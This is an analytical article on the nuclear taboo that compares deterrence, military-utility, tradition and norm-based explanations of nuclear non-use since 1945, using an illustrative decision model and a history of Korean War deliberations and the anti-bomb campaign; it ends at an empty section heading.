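# The nuclear taboo: whether a norm, rather than self-interest, explains the non-use of nuclear weapons

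## Eighty years without nuclear use and the explanations offered for it

The nuclear taboo is a norm, or supposed norm, that makes it wrong in itself for a state to use a nuclear weapon against an opponent who has not used one. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. No state has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since, a record that scholars call non-use. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and several have fought long wars since 1945, and lost some, without using one. Scholars disagree about why. Some give part of the credit to the taboo, while others think that fear of retaliation, the weapons' limited military worth or worry about setting a precedent explains the record, and that moral belief adds little.

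Few people expected the record to last. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The American economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to find the forecast extravagant. At the height of the arms race in the 1980s, the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons (Tannenwald 2007), and armed forces had extensive plans for firing them. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist who has argued most fully for the taboo, adds in *The Nuclear Taboo* that a weapon that proves useful once rarely goes unused the next time.

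### Where deterrence runs out

The standard explanation of non-use is deterrence, or restraint that comes from fear of retaliation. Kenneth Waltz, one of its firmest defenders, thought that leaders needed no subtle reasoning to see the folly of a strike that may bring a nuclear strike in return. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999), an article that shares its title with her later book, accepts this account for the United States and the Soviet Union from about the late 1950s, when Soviet forces were becoming able to retaliate against American territory.

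Non-use is harder to explain when the opponent had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist T. V. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, counted ten significant wars between nuclear states and non-nuclear adversaries: Korea, Suez, Algeria, Vietnam, the Middle East war of 1973, China's war with Vietnam in 1979, Afghanistan, the Falklands, Lebanon and the Gulf War of 1991. In five of them, the non-nuclear side began the war or mounted major attacks. For instance, China sent its armies against American troops in Korea, and Argentina invaded the Falklands, which belonged to a nuclear power. None of these attackers could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and neither could the Vietnamese forces that outlasted the United States or the Afghan fighters who outlasted the Soviet Union.

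Tannenwald adds similar puzzles. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and then an overwhelming lead, but it did not exploit this advantage. Small states without nuclear weapons do not live in daily fear of states that have them. Sweden and Switzerland could have built a bomb but chose not to, even though neither had an American guarantee of protection.

Some of these observations are stronger evidence than others. Sweden's choice concerns acquiring weapons, so it bears on use only indirectly. A defender of deterrence can also point out that some non-nuclear states had a nuclear-armed patron. American leaders who considered bombing China or North Vietnam had to consider Moscow's response too. This argument is much weaker for the Falklands, since Argentina had no such patron. It does not apply at all before August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its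 first bomb, but the United States fought no war in those four postwar years that would have tempted it to use nuclear weapons. Deterrence therefore leaves some of the record unexplained, though less than Tannenwald's list suggests.

There is also a gap in the evidence where deterrence looks strongest, between the superpowers. They never fought a conventional war against each other, so nobody could observe them withholding nuclear weapons during one. James Lee Ray and John Mueller separately argued from this that a growing general aversion to major war might explain the whole record of non-use. Tannenwald takes the argument seriously but replies that there were many smaller wars, which deterrence explains least well. Her reply seems right as far as it goes, because an aversion to major war does not explain why states that were already fighting, and in some cases losing, did not use their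 nuclear weapons.

### Little use, a tradition, or a taboo

States may have refrained from using nuclear weapons because the weapons would have done them little good. Mueller speaks of their "non-usefulness" and thinks their military utility, meaning what they would achieve beyond what conventional weapons would, has been close to nothing in every war since 1945. Mueller (2018) wrote that their impact on international affairs "has been minor compared with the sums and words ...". Those sums include the five to ten trillion dollars that the United States spent on its arsenal during the Cold War. Paul argues that states in limited wars usually fight over territory or a diplomatic aim, which a nuclear strike may be unable to deliver, and that a strike could badly shake the morale of the side that launched it.

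This view is attractive because it is simple, since nobody needs a norm against doing something pointless. But it cannot rest on the size of the weapons alone. Schelling pointed out that by the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought these small weapons should be exempt from the stigma. Tannenwald gives the example of Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, against whom a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians. The explanation also becomes circular if the only proof that a weapon had no use is that nobody used it, so its supporters need some independent measure of what a strike would have achieved.

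Schelling attributed the restraint to a convention. He liked that "conventional" weapons are both the ordinary ones and the ones that states have come, as if by agreement, to regard as ordinary. He thought nuclear weapons were unique largely because everybody perceives them as unique. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Paul quotes, he described "a jointly recognized expectation that they may not be used", which persists even though governments declare themselves ready to use them and might gain a tactical advantage by doing so. In this sense, the tradition of non-use is restraint sustained by precedent and mutual expectation. Each state holds back because it fears what others will do if it breaks the pattern.

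A pattern of non-use becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used nuclear weapons against another. The phrase impressed Schelling, who took Johnson to mean that the United States, and perhaps the nuclear powers together, had built up an investment that any use would destroy. The investment could grow even if nobody acknowledged it. Soviet officials in the 1960s denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on making aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling considered this arms control, as real as a signed treaty.

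He also noticed how strongly people defended the line between nuclear and conventional arms. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills by radiation with comparatively little blast, argued that its limited destructiveness would tempt someone to use it and so blur that line. Critics of "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers proposed for digging canals and harbours, feared that the world would get used to seeing nuclear explosions.

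*Taboo or tradition?* (Paul, 2010) explains how a tradition of non-use might form. Nuclear attacks have horrendous material effects, so a state that launched one would damage its reputation. The prospect of that damage deters the state from attacking, which Paul calls self-deterrence, and repeated self-deterrence becomes a tradition. The tradition only partly restrains states, and they can change it under enough material and political pressure. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, also prefers the word "tradition" and attributes the restraint to prudence, because leaders worry about setting a precedent that others might one day follow against them.

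Tannenwald makes the stronger claim that nobody can explain the whole pattern of non-use without a taboo, and that there might have been more use in its absence. She does not hold that the taboo is the sole explanation, or even that it explains most of non-use. By a norm she means a shared expectation about behaviour, a standard of right or wrong. A taboo is an especially forceful norm that protects a society against behaviour it regards as dangerous, and it typically covers things people do not do, say or touch. The word came into nuclear politics from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, who complained in October 1953 that the United States must somehow "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". Tannenwald keeps the word because political and military leaders used it. She concedes that the early norm had few of a taboo's qualities, which she lists as "absoluteness,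 unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness", but it acquired more of them with time.

Paul finds even this far-fetched. He objects that a taboo by its nature forbids people to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have military strategies that call for nuclear use in certain circumstances and have considered use in many crises. Paul wrote of a "nuclear taboo" in 1995, but said at the time that he was using the word figuratively and loosely. He knew the strict definition from the sociologist Hutton Webster, who held that a real taboo allows no reflection, reasoning or discussion.

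Plans for first use, unlike plans to retaliate, are evidence against a ban on first use, and the United States has never renounced first use. The objection therefore rules out an absolute prohibition that nobody may even discuss. A strong moral norm could still exist, since most people have a strong norm against killing yet can describe circumstances in which they would kill. Whether "taboo" is the right word matters less than whether the people who decided against nuclear use did so partly because they thought it wrong.

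### Consequences, appropriateness and the effects of a norm

Political scientists usually put that question in terms taken from James March and Johan Olsen, two scholars of organisations and politics. A person who follows the logic of consequences lists the options, estimates the results of each and picks the best. A person who follows the logic of appropriateness asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in it. The taboo explanation relies on the logic of appropriateness. Deterrence, military utility and the tradition of non-use all rely on the logic of consequences, because a leader who fears retaliation or a bad precedent is looking ahead to results.

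People object to nuclear use for both consequentialist and non-consequentialist reasons. In his lecture, Schelling recalled two kinds of answer to the question of what would be so terrible about using one small nuclear weapon, such as a depth charge against a submarine far out at sea. Some people talked about bright lines and slippery slopes, and compared the first small bomb to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic. Others felt that anyone who had to ask would not understand the answer. Only the first answer is consequentialist, although both lead to the same policy. Schelling also recalled a scheme from the 1970s to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it unanimously. Because they gave no argument, their reaction does not look much like a calculation about precedent.

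Tannenwald distinguishes three effects of a norm. The regulative effect is to constrain behaviour that would exist without the norm, as the rule against first use does. Constitutive effects are deeper, because the norm helps to create the categories in which people think and the identities they claim. People come to class nuclear arms as "weapons of mass destruction", apart from "conventional" ones, and to see abstaining from them as part of being a civilised state. A phrase that circulated during the Gulf War, "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons", expresses both ideas.

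The permissive effects Tannenwald describes are a by-product of the same categories. People who are horrified by one class of weapon may scrutinize others less. The United States dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam equal in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and she suggests that the nuclear taboo may shield such weapons from condemnation, which would be a moral drawback alongside its benefit.

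Constitutive effects also make it harder to test the explanations against one another and measure how much of non-use each accounts for. Suppose that planners reject a nuclear strike because they lack suitable weapons or trained crews. They may lack them because an earlier government already thought of the weapons as unusable and spent its money elsewhere. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, campaigned for larger conventional forces in Europe so that NATO would rely less on nuclear ones. Every conventional division this campaign produced lowered the military utility of a nuclear strike. A later observer who attributed non-use to low utility alone would miss whatever part the norm had in lowering that utility.

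### Why non-use alone cannot settle the matter

A small model makes the difficulty exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published work.

Take a state at war with an opponent who has no nuclear weapons. The state could gain g by using one nuclear weapon once. With probability q this use ends the tradition of non-use, and the state then loses L in every later period, because it has to live among states that treat nuclear weapons as ordinary arms. The state discounts the future by a factor d per period: a loss of 1 in the next period counts as d today, a loss of 1 in the period after that as d², and so on. Using the weapon also carries a moral cost m, which does not depend on anything that happens later. The expected future losses are qL(d + d² + d³ + …), and this series adds up to qLd/(1 − d). So the state refrains when

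g < m + qLd/(1 − d)

Let q = 0.5, L = 2 and d = 0.9. The last term, which measures prudence about the future, is then 0.5 × 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the moral cost m is 3, the state refrains whenever the gain is below 12. But it would have refrained out of prudence alone if the gain were below 9, and it uses the weapon despite the norm if the gain is above 12. The moral cost changes the decision only when the gain is between 9 and 12, so only those cases reveal the norm.

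If the gains from using nuclear weapons in the ten wars on Paul's list had been spread evenly from 0 to 12, the norm would have prevented their use in two or three of those wars. If Mueller is right that the gains were all near zero, the norm prevented their use in none. A historian who knows only the outcomes can't distinguish these possibilities, because nuclear weapons went unused in all ten wars either way.

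Each explanation is a claim about the size of one term in the inequality. Mueller thinks that g is small. Schelling, Paul and Sagan think the term for prudence is large, and Tannenwald thinks the moral term, m, is large enough to matter. Deterrence would add the expected damage from retaliation to the right-hand side, but the example omits it because the opponent has no bomb. Strictly, a moral term of 3 describes a norm that a large enough gain could outweigh. Under a taboo in Webster's sense, the leader would never compare g with anything, which would make a visible difference only if the gain exceeded 12.

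Paul's 1995 argument for the taboo was weak because he inferred it from a pattern of behaviour that prudence about precedent would also have produced. He reasoned that a prohibition must be at work because nuclear states had refrained from using nuclear weapons even when an attack would have made military sense and no treaty explicitly banned their use. Tannenwald avoids this mistake by defining the taboo as the belief about the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, which means she has to find evidence of the belief.

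The model also does not clearly classify one case that matters in practice. A leader with no scruples about nuclear weapons may refrain from using them because voters and allies do have scruples and would punish a strike at once. A purely self-interested leader would count this immediate loss of reputation as a consequence, but it exists only because other people hold the norm. The loss of reputation Paul describes and the regulative effect of Tannenwald's taboo overlap almost completely here, and Paul and Tannenwald disagree more about labels than about how such leaders reasoned.

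Nobody knows q. Schelling asked whether the tradition could have recovered once broken, and whether Nixon in Vietnam or Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands would have felt the weight of the precedent if Truman had used atomic bombs in Korea. He could imagine the horror of Hiroshima repeating itself and strengthening the curse on nuclear weapons, but he could equally imagine the weapons emerging from long disuse as effective military instruments. If the tradition would recover from a single breach, q is low and a state risks little by committing one, so a more robust tradition gives states a weaker prudential reason to respect it.

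### More states with nuclear weapons

In the model so far, only one state can break the tradition. If each of n other actors also has a 0.01 probability per period of breaking it for reasons of its own, the tradition has a 0.99^n chance of surviving a period in which the state itself does not break it. A future loss counts against the state's own decision only if the tradition would otherwise have lasted that long. So d(0.99^n) replaces d, and the prudence term shrinks.

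| Other actors who might break the tradition | Adjusted discount factor | Term for prudence | Moral cost | Gain at which the state uses the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 3 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 4.9 | 3 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 3 | 6.3 |

Any nuclear-armed state today faces eight others. Consider a war in which a nuclear strike would bring a gain of 7. If there were no other nuclear-armed states, prudence alone would restrain the state. With eight others, prudence is no longer enough, and the state refrains only because of the moral cost. With sixteen, it uses the weapon. The state has less reason to preserve non-use if others will probably soon end it. This calculation may be too optimistic, because the other states face the same incentives, and the 0.01 probability that each will use the weapon should rise as their own prudential reasons weaken.

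On these numbers, the norm accounts for a quarter of the restraint when the tradition depends on one state alone, and nearly half when it also depends on sixteen others, which is a reason to care more about moral norms as the number of actors grows. But this assumes that m stays at 3 whatever the others do, which is doubtful. Tannenwald lists both "because of who we are" and "because it isn't done by anyone" among the kinds of reasoning that would indicate a taboo. If another state used the bomb, a leader could still refrain for the first reason, but the second would no longer be true. So a moral norm may also weaken when others break it, though perhaps more slowly than prudence does, and a breach that horrified the world might strengthen it.

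### What would favour each explanation

If outcomes cannot show which explanation is right, the evidence has to come from how people reached their decisions, or from situations in which one part of the inequality changes and the others stay the same.

If deterrence explains non-use, leaders should ask about retaliation first, and should come closer to using nuclear weapons against an enemy that has neither a bomb nor a nuclear-armed patron. The Cold War is of limited help in testing this. American officials talked of using nuclear weapons more often and more loosely in the 1950s than they did later, but either a growing taboo or the growing Soviet arsenal could explain the change. Tannenwald acknowledges that the American shift towards conventional forces also fits both the taboo and the stalemate that followed when the two arsenals reached parity.

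Mueller's view would gain support if military staffs had looked for targets and found none worth a nuclear weapon, or had reported that conventional bombs would work as well. If he is right, leaders should also become more willing to use nuclear weapons as the weapons' advantage grows, for example when engineers produce a smaller and more accurate bomb. If an adviser shows that a strike would work and the leader still refuses, something other than uselessness explains the refusal.

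The tradition account has a more distinctive implication: restraint should depend on how much leaders value the future, because the precedent they protect benefits them only later. In the model, as d falls towards zero, the term for prudence vanishes and the moral cost remains. A ruler who expects to lose the war, and with it his power or his life, should therefore find the tradition a poor reason to hold back. The same applies to a state that thinks it can avoid setting a precedent by presenting its strike as a special case, or that has just seen another state set one. Open discussion of precedent in the records would also support this account.

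As evidence of the taboo, Tannenwald looks for what she calls "taboo talk". In its weakest form, a speaker mentions other people's feelings about nuclear use as one more disadvantage. In the stronger form, the speaker says that nuclear use is simply wrong, without listing its effects. Politicians have reasons to sound more moral than they are, so their private remarks should count for more than their speeches. Tannenwald fairly points out that even officials who resented the norm and wanted to abolish it, as Dulles did, spoke as if it bound them. But Dulles's complaints about the norm prove only that he believed others held it. The strongest evidence would be a leader who admits that nuclear weapons would bring a military advantage and has no retaliation to fear, but refuses in private to use them because it would be wrong. A shift in the burden of proof would also be evidence. In 1945 it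 lay on the few officials who doubted that the bomb should be used. If the taboo is real, it should since have moved to anyone who proposes using it.

A lack of recorded discussion about nuclear use is especially hard to interpret. As Tannenwald recognises, people who have fully absorbed a taboo no longer state it, so the archives contain no mention of it. The archives would look the same if nobody had thought the weapons worth discussing. Schelling remarked that nuclear use in the Soviet war in Afghanistan "wouldn't even have been thought of", and he took this as a sign of how deep the inhibition went. Mueller could instead conclude that nothing in Afghanistan was worth a nuclear weapon. Historians can sometimes distinguish between these explanations by finding an officer who did raise the option and reading how the others answered. Experimenters can use surveys that hold the military gain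 and the number of civilian deaths constant and change only the type of weapon, although the respondents are not fighting a war.

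## The Korean War and the campaign to stigmatise the bomb

Korea was the first war after 1945 in which American officers proposed using the bomb and other officials had to answer them. Many of those answers survive in declassified minutes. They are easier to judge when compared with the record of August 1945, when those who wanted to use the bomb hardly needed to give a reason.

President Harry Truman's advisers saw the attack on Hiroshima as a continuation of the bombing already under way. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) cites estimates that the fire-bombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people and that the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 80,000 immediately. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of modern war. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that the war's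 barbarities had already destroyed the older moral limits. Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, questioned the morality of dropping the bomb without warning but did not change the plan. Planners had always expected to use any available bomb on Germany, and once Germany surrendered they expected to use it on Japan.

Truman soon grew uneasy about the bomb. On 10 August 1945, after seeing reports and photographs from Japan, he halted further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he put the bomb in the custody of a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He later defended keeping it from the armed forces because, he said, it was used "to wipe out women and children", not for military purposes.

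But one president's revulsion is not a shared norm, and it did not commit him to anything. Butterworth's *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs* summarises a 1948 policy paper that recommended full preparation for prompt atomic war but no decision yet for or against it. In 1949 Truman said he would not hesitate to make the Hiroshima decision again, and the State Department's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) includes the remark.

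### Truman's government, 1950–51

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. At the end of November a large Chinese army attacked the United Nations forces, most of them American, and outright defeat looked possible for some weeks. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the year before but had little ability to strike the United States.

The State Department had already considered using the bomb. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) describes a memo of 4 November by Paul Nitze, the department's director of policy planning. Nitze thought that a bomb dropped only on military targets might help the UN forces and would harm few civilians. He still advised against it, because the Americans were fighting in the UN's name and atomic use could "leave us in a disadvantageous moral position". He was concerned with how others would judge the United States, but he assumed they would do so on moral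 grounds.

Four days later an officer in the department's Far East bureau made the point more precisely in a memorandum quoted by Tannenwald. The officer warned that even if atomic bombs achieved no more than conventional ones, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different", because people saw the A-bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". This comparison assumes equal damage, so only the weapon differs. The war provided a rough version of the same comparison. American aircraft devastated North Korea with conventional bombs, as *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, an article in *Small Wars Journal*, points out, but dropped no atomic bombs.

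On 30 November Truman told reporters that the bomb's use was under active consideration, and he wrongly added that field commanders would decide. The White House corrected him, but Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in alarm. According to Jessup (1950), *Memorandum for the Record*, Truman promised Attlee on 7 December not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down made it no better. The next day his officials recalled how much Congress had resented an earlier agreement requiring British consent, and they redrafted the communiqué to say only that Truman hoped never to need the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed. The Americans then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. Allied opinion drew a spoken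 promise from Truman, but his government would not make it binding.

The pressure on Truman to hold back came largely from abroad. According to the Federation of American Scientists, India reportedly told Britain that the first power to use another atomic bomb against Asians would be finished in the Far East. The University of Toronto Libraries' *3 December 1950, Korea and the Atomic Bomb* records that Canadian diplomats feared for the unity of the Atlantic allies and thought that using the bomb in Korea would waste the "ultimate strategic weapon in an area of secondary importance". In a Gallup poll that November, more Americans favoured dropping the bomb if the country went to war with Communist China (45 per cent) than opposed it (38 per cent).

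The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had military reasons for not using the bomb. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe. They also saw few useful targets in Korea and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. However, in *The 66th CCF Army at Taechon, Korea, as an Atomic Target*, a 1951 study for the American command, Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues concluded that a single bomb could have destroyed a Chinese army of three divisions as a fighting force on the night of 25–26 November 1950, provided the army was where intelligence placed it. They gave that intelligence a low rating. The Hudson Harbor exercise in the autumn of 1951 confirmed how hard it was to find large bodies of troops in time.

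Tannenwald notices that officers who favoured using the bomb found good targets, while those who opposed it found none, with hardly any exceptions. She also suggests that American forces were badly prepared for atomic war on the battlefield partly because Truman had shown so little interest in it before 1950. That is plausible, but finding a moving army in time was a real problem whatever anyone thought of the bomb.

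Fear of Soviet entry mattered most at the start of the war. As the fighting went on and Moscow stayed cautious, American leaders took more risks. In April 1951 the Truman administration gave General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander, authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

The clearest moral statements were made in retrospect. Dean Rusk, then assistant secretary of state for the Far East, recalled that all-out war on China would have meant destroying its cities, and that Americans "would have worn the mark of Cain for generations". Ridgway wrote in 1967 that atomic use, except in retaliation or for national survival, was "the ultimate in immorality". Truman recalled that he could not order "the slaughter of 25,000,000", and immediately added that he could not order a third world war. These memories may be accurate, but by the time the men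 recorded them, claiming moral restraint as a motive reflected well on them.

Two generals who favoured using the bomb in Korea are useful witnesses because they had no wish to flatter those who held back. Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Pentagon's atomic weapons project, urged the Joint Chiefs to use it and found them "lukewarm". He knew that many Americans opposed the idea "for idealistic, moral, or other reasons". James Gavin complained in 1958 that there had been worthwhile targets in the summer of 1950 "if we had had the moral courage" to attack them. Both accounts confirm that advocates of the bomb felt they were arguing against a moral inhibition. But both men also had a motive to blame moral squeamishness for the army's failure to win the war.

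### Eisenhower and Dulles in 1953

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the war was in stalemate and the shortage of atomic bombs had largely ended. Tannenwald puts the American stockpile at 1,187 bombs that year, up from 250 in 1949, and it now included smaller tactical weapons. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to be free to use them.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) covers a session on 11 February about the Kaesong area, a zone of about 28 square miles that the armistice talks had made immune from attack. American commanders believed it was full of Chinese troops, and Eisenhower thought it a good target for tactical atomic weapons. Dulles raised "the moral problem" and said the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, a "false distinction" that he wanted to break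 down. Eisenhower added that if the allies objected, he might ask them to send three or more extra divisions instead.

The soldiers were more sceptical. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records a meeting with diplomats in late March at which General Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, said that the Chinese had dug in along 150 miles of front, and that tests the week before had shown how close to an explosion well-entrenched men could survive. The port of Pusan, through which the UN forces drew most of their supplies, was a far better target for a Soviet bomb, he added. Nitze told the same meeting that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to atomic use, only advantages to weigh against disadvantages. A year later he wrote to a friend that he found nuclear weapons "offensive to all morality". He could have held both views at once, and official minutes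 were more likely to record the first.

On 31 March a civilian adviser, Deane Malott, proposed using "a couple of atomic weapons". Eisenhower replied that perhaps the United States should, but that the effect on its allies would be serious, because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war between the superpowers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that he and Dulles nevertheless agreed that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons" would have to end. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an A-bomb given world opinion at the time.

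Two days later the Council's planners set out the arguments in *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea*, which Lay (1953) circulated. It contained no moral objection as such. The disadvantages it listed included the drain on the stockpile, retaliation against UN ports, loss of allied support and the setting of a precedent. The planners also restated the existing rules, which were stricter for chemical weapons than for atomic ones. American forces could use chemical weapons only in retaliation, but the president could approve atomic weapons to avert a "military disaster".

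In May Eisenhower pressed harder, suggesting four North Korean airfields as a test for an atomic bomb. He said the government had to treat the bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that the airfields were useful targets. A week later the Chiefs' representatives told the Council that atomic weapons would be "highly advantageous" outside Korea, against China. Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, expected the allied system in Europe to fall apart temporarily, but thought that after a quick victory many friends would "climb back on the victorious bandwagon". Eisenhower answered that many Europeans thought global war worse than surrender to communism, according to the State Department's *Memorandum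 of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

On 20 May the Council adopted the Chiefs' plan as "a general guide" in case the talks failed. The plan called for extending the war beyond Korea and using atomic bombs, possibly in May 1954. Collins outlined how American forces would first use mustard gas to drive the Chinese out of their positions and then hit them with atomic weapons, so the plan would also have broken the stricter rule on gas. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that Eisenhower's "only real worry" was Soviet intervention, especially air attacks on Japanese cities.

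A few weeks later China accepted terms, before Eisenhower had to decide whether to use atomic weapons, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. Eisenhower's administration later credited its atomic threats for the settlement, but historians dispute that claim.

| Reason against atomic use | Truman's government | Eisenhower's government | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet entry | Strong at first, then weaker | Eisenhower's main worry about the May plan | Deterrence |
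| Scarcity of bombs | Important to the Joint Chiefs | Minor | Military utility |
| Poor targets | Disputed among officers | Widely accepted inside Korea, not for China | Military utility |
| Allied and world opinion | Important from the start | The obstacle Dulles stressed most | Depends on why people objected |
| Moral objection | Mostly in later recollections | Attributed to other people | Taboo |

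Tannenwald writes that Eisenhower and Dulles seemed far more concerned about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. This fits the discussions of February and March well, but not that of 20 May, when a real plan was under discussion and Eisenhower repeatedly raised the Soviet air force. She also finds little concern in this period about the long-term consequences of showing that the weapons were usable. The planners' worry about precedent is only a partial exception, since they were thinking mainly of Pusan and Inchon in the same war. The Korean documents offer very little support for Schelling's kind of argument, which concerns a tradition worth preserving for decades.

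She herself concludes only that the taboo prevented the casual use of atomic weapons in 1953 and so allowed time for other things to happen.

### How the bomb came to be set apart

The "tabu" that Eisenhower wanted to destroy had not existed eight years earlier. In 1945 there were two precedents for how people might come to see the bomb. It could become one more weapon for bombing cities, as the US Air Force assumed, or it could become like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not on the battlefields of the Second. In the Franck report of June 1945, a group of atomic scientists hoped for the second outcome, which American officials feared. When reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, tried to play them down, apparently because radiation made the bomb seem like poison gas.

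The category of "weapons of mass destruction" arose partly by accident. In November 1945 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush drafted a phrase about weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", by which he mainly meant biological weapons. The United Nations General Assembly repeated the phrase in its first resolution, in January 1946, which created a commission to make proposals for eliminating atomic weapons. In August 1948 another UN commission formally defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. This gave diplomats a category that grouped the atomic bomb with gas and separated it from ordinary explosives.

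The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in that distinction, because the United States led in atomic weapons. Through the 1940s and 1950s, Soviet diplomats regularly proposed banning the use of atomic weapons, even as their country built its own. The communist-led World Peace Council organised the Stockholm petition of 1950 to ban the bomb, and Tannenwald reports that 500 million people signed it. The organisers were seeking an advantage for the Soviet Union, but many signatories presumably wanted a ban for its own sake. Western governments rejected a ban without verified disarmament, yet they felt obliged to keep negotiating to avoid looking immoral, and each round of talks gave the bomb's opponents another chance to make their case in public.

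The campaign to stigmatise the bomb influenced people who had no objection of their own. On 1 December 1950 an editorial in the American newspaper *The Charlotte News* found no moral difference between the atomic bomb and other means of mass destruction, but accepted that the arms-control talks and Russian propaganda had made the bomb a moral question.

At first few people were convinced opponents of the bomb, mainly pacifists, some church leaders and some atomic scientists. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima defied American occupation rules to hold the first rally for abolition. The movement grew much larger after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, in the Pacific, spread radioactive fallout over nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and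 milk products, so people far from any war now had reason to think that nuclear weapons were harming their children.

Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, appealed by radio for an end to testing. In Britain, the leaders of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament argued mainly on moral grounds. Americans formed the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, and from 1957 some protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into test zones. By explaining radiation and fallout, scientists and campaigners changed the common picture of the bomb from a very large explosive to something more like a poison, the association Groves had tried to prevent. In the mid-1950s American polls also began to show majorities against first use, well before most leaders considered ruling it out.

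Non-nuclear states had both self-interested and moral reasons to stigmatise the bomb. They could not retaliate against a nuclear attack, so a norm against nuclear use protected them most. Many of their citizens and leaders also thought nuclear weapons abhorrent, and the objection was stronger in Asia because people remembered that the first victims were Asian. India called for a halt to testing in 1954. In 1961 African and Asian states sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution declaring nuclear use contrary to the UN Charter, and the Assembly passed it although the United States, Britain and France voted against it. The resolution was not binding, but it obliged the nuclear powers to defend their position in public.

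The American government fought the campaign to stigmatise the bomb. In October 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and in December 1954 NATO formally adopted a policy of using them first against a Soviet conventional attack. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953), officials also recommended transferring finished bombs from civilian to military custody, which would undo Truman's separation of the two. Dulles argued in speeches and articles that small nuclear weapons need not cause mass destruction. Governments spied on peace groups and suppressed information about radiation.

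Dulles said the same things in private as in public, which suggests that his campaign was not just a bluff to frighten Moscow, and he plainly thought he had a moral argument to answer. In May 1957 he told the National Security Council that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, believed "as a result of deep religious feelings" that using nuclear weapons was wrong. If the United States used them in local wars, Dulles said, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. He expected opinion to change eventually. Eisenhower remarked in August 1958 that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful, but not as powerful as world opinion.

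That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing, and in 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere. Tannenwald says that no government had ever accepted a ban on testing a weapon before. Public pressure was a major cause, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened both superpowers, and their growing ability to destroy each other gave them reason to show restraint for their own safety. Tannenwald says the superpower stalemate contributed in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. The Korean minutes support this order of events, because they show Dulles already complaining of the inhibition in February 1953, when the Soviet Union could do the United States little damage.

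Soviet self-interest does not make the norm a fraud. A propaganda campaign against a weapon works only if the audience is ready to find the weapon repugnant, and the Soviet government could not have created Adenauer's religious feelings. But conviction does not fully explain the norm either. Diplomats had built the category before the protesters arrived, for reasons that were often cynical or had little to do with the atomic bomb, and the protest then gave it emotional force.

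### Whether fear of condemnation counts as a moral cause

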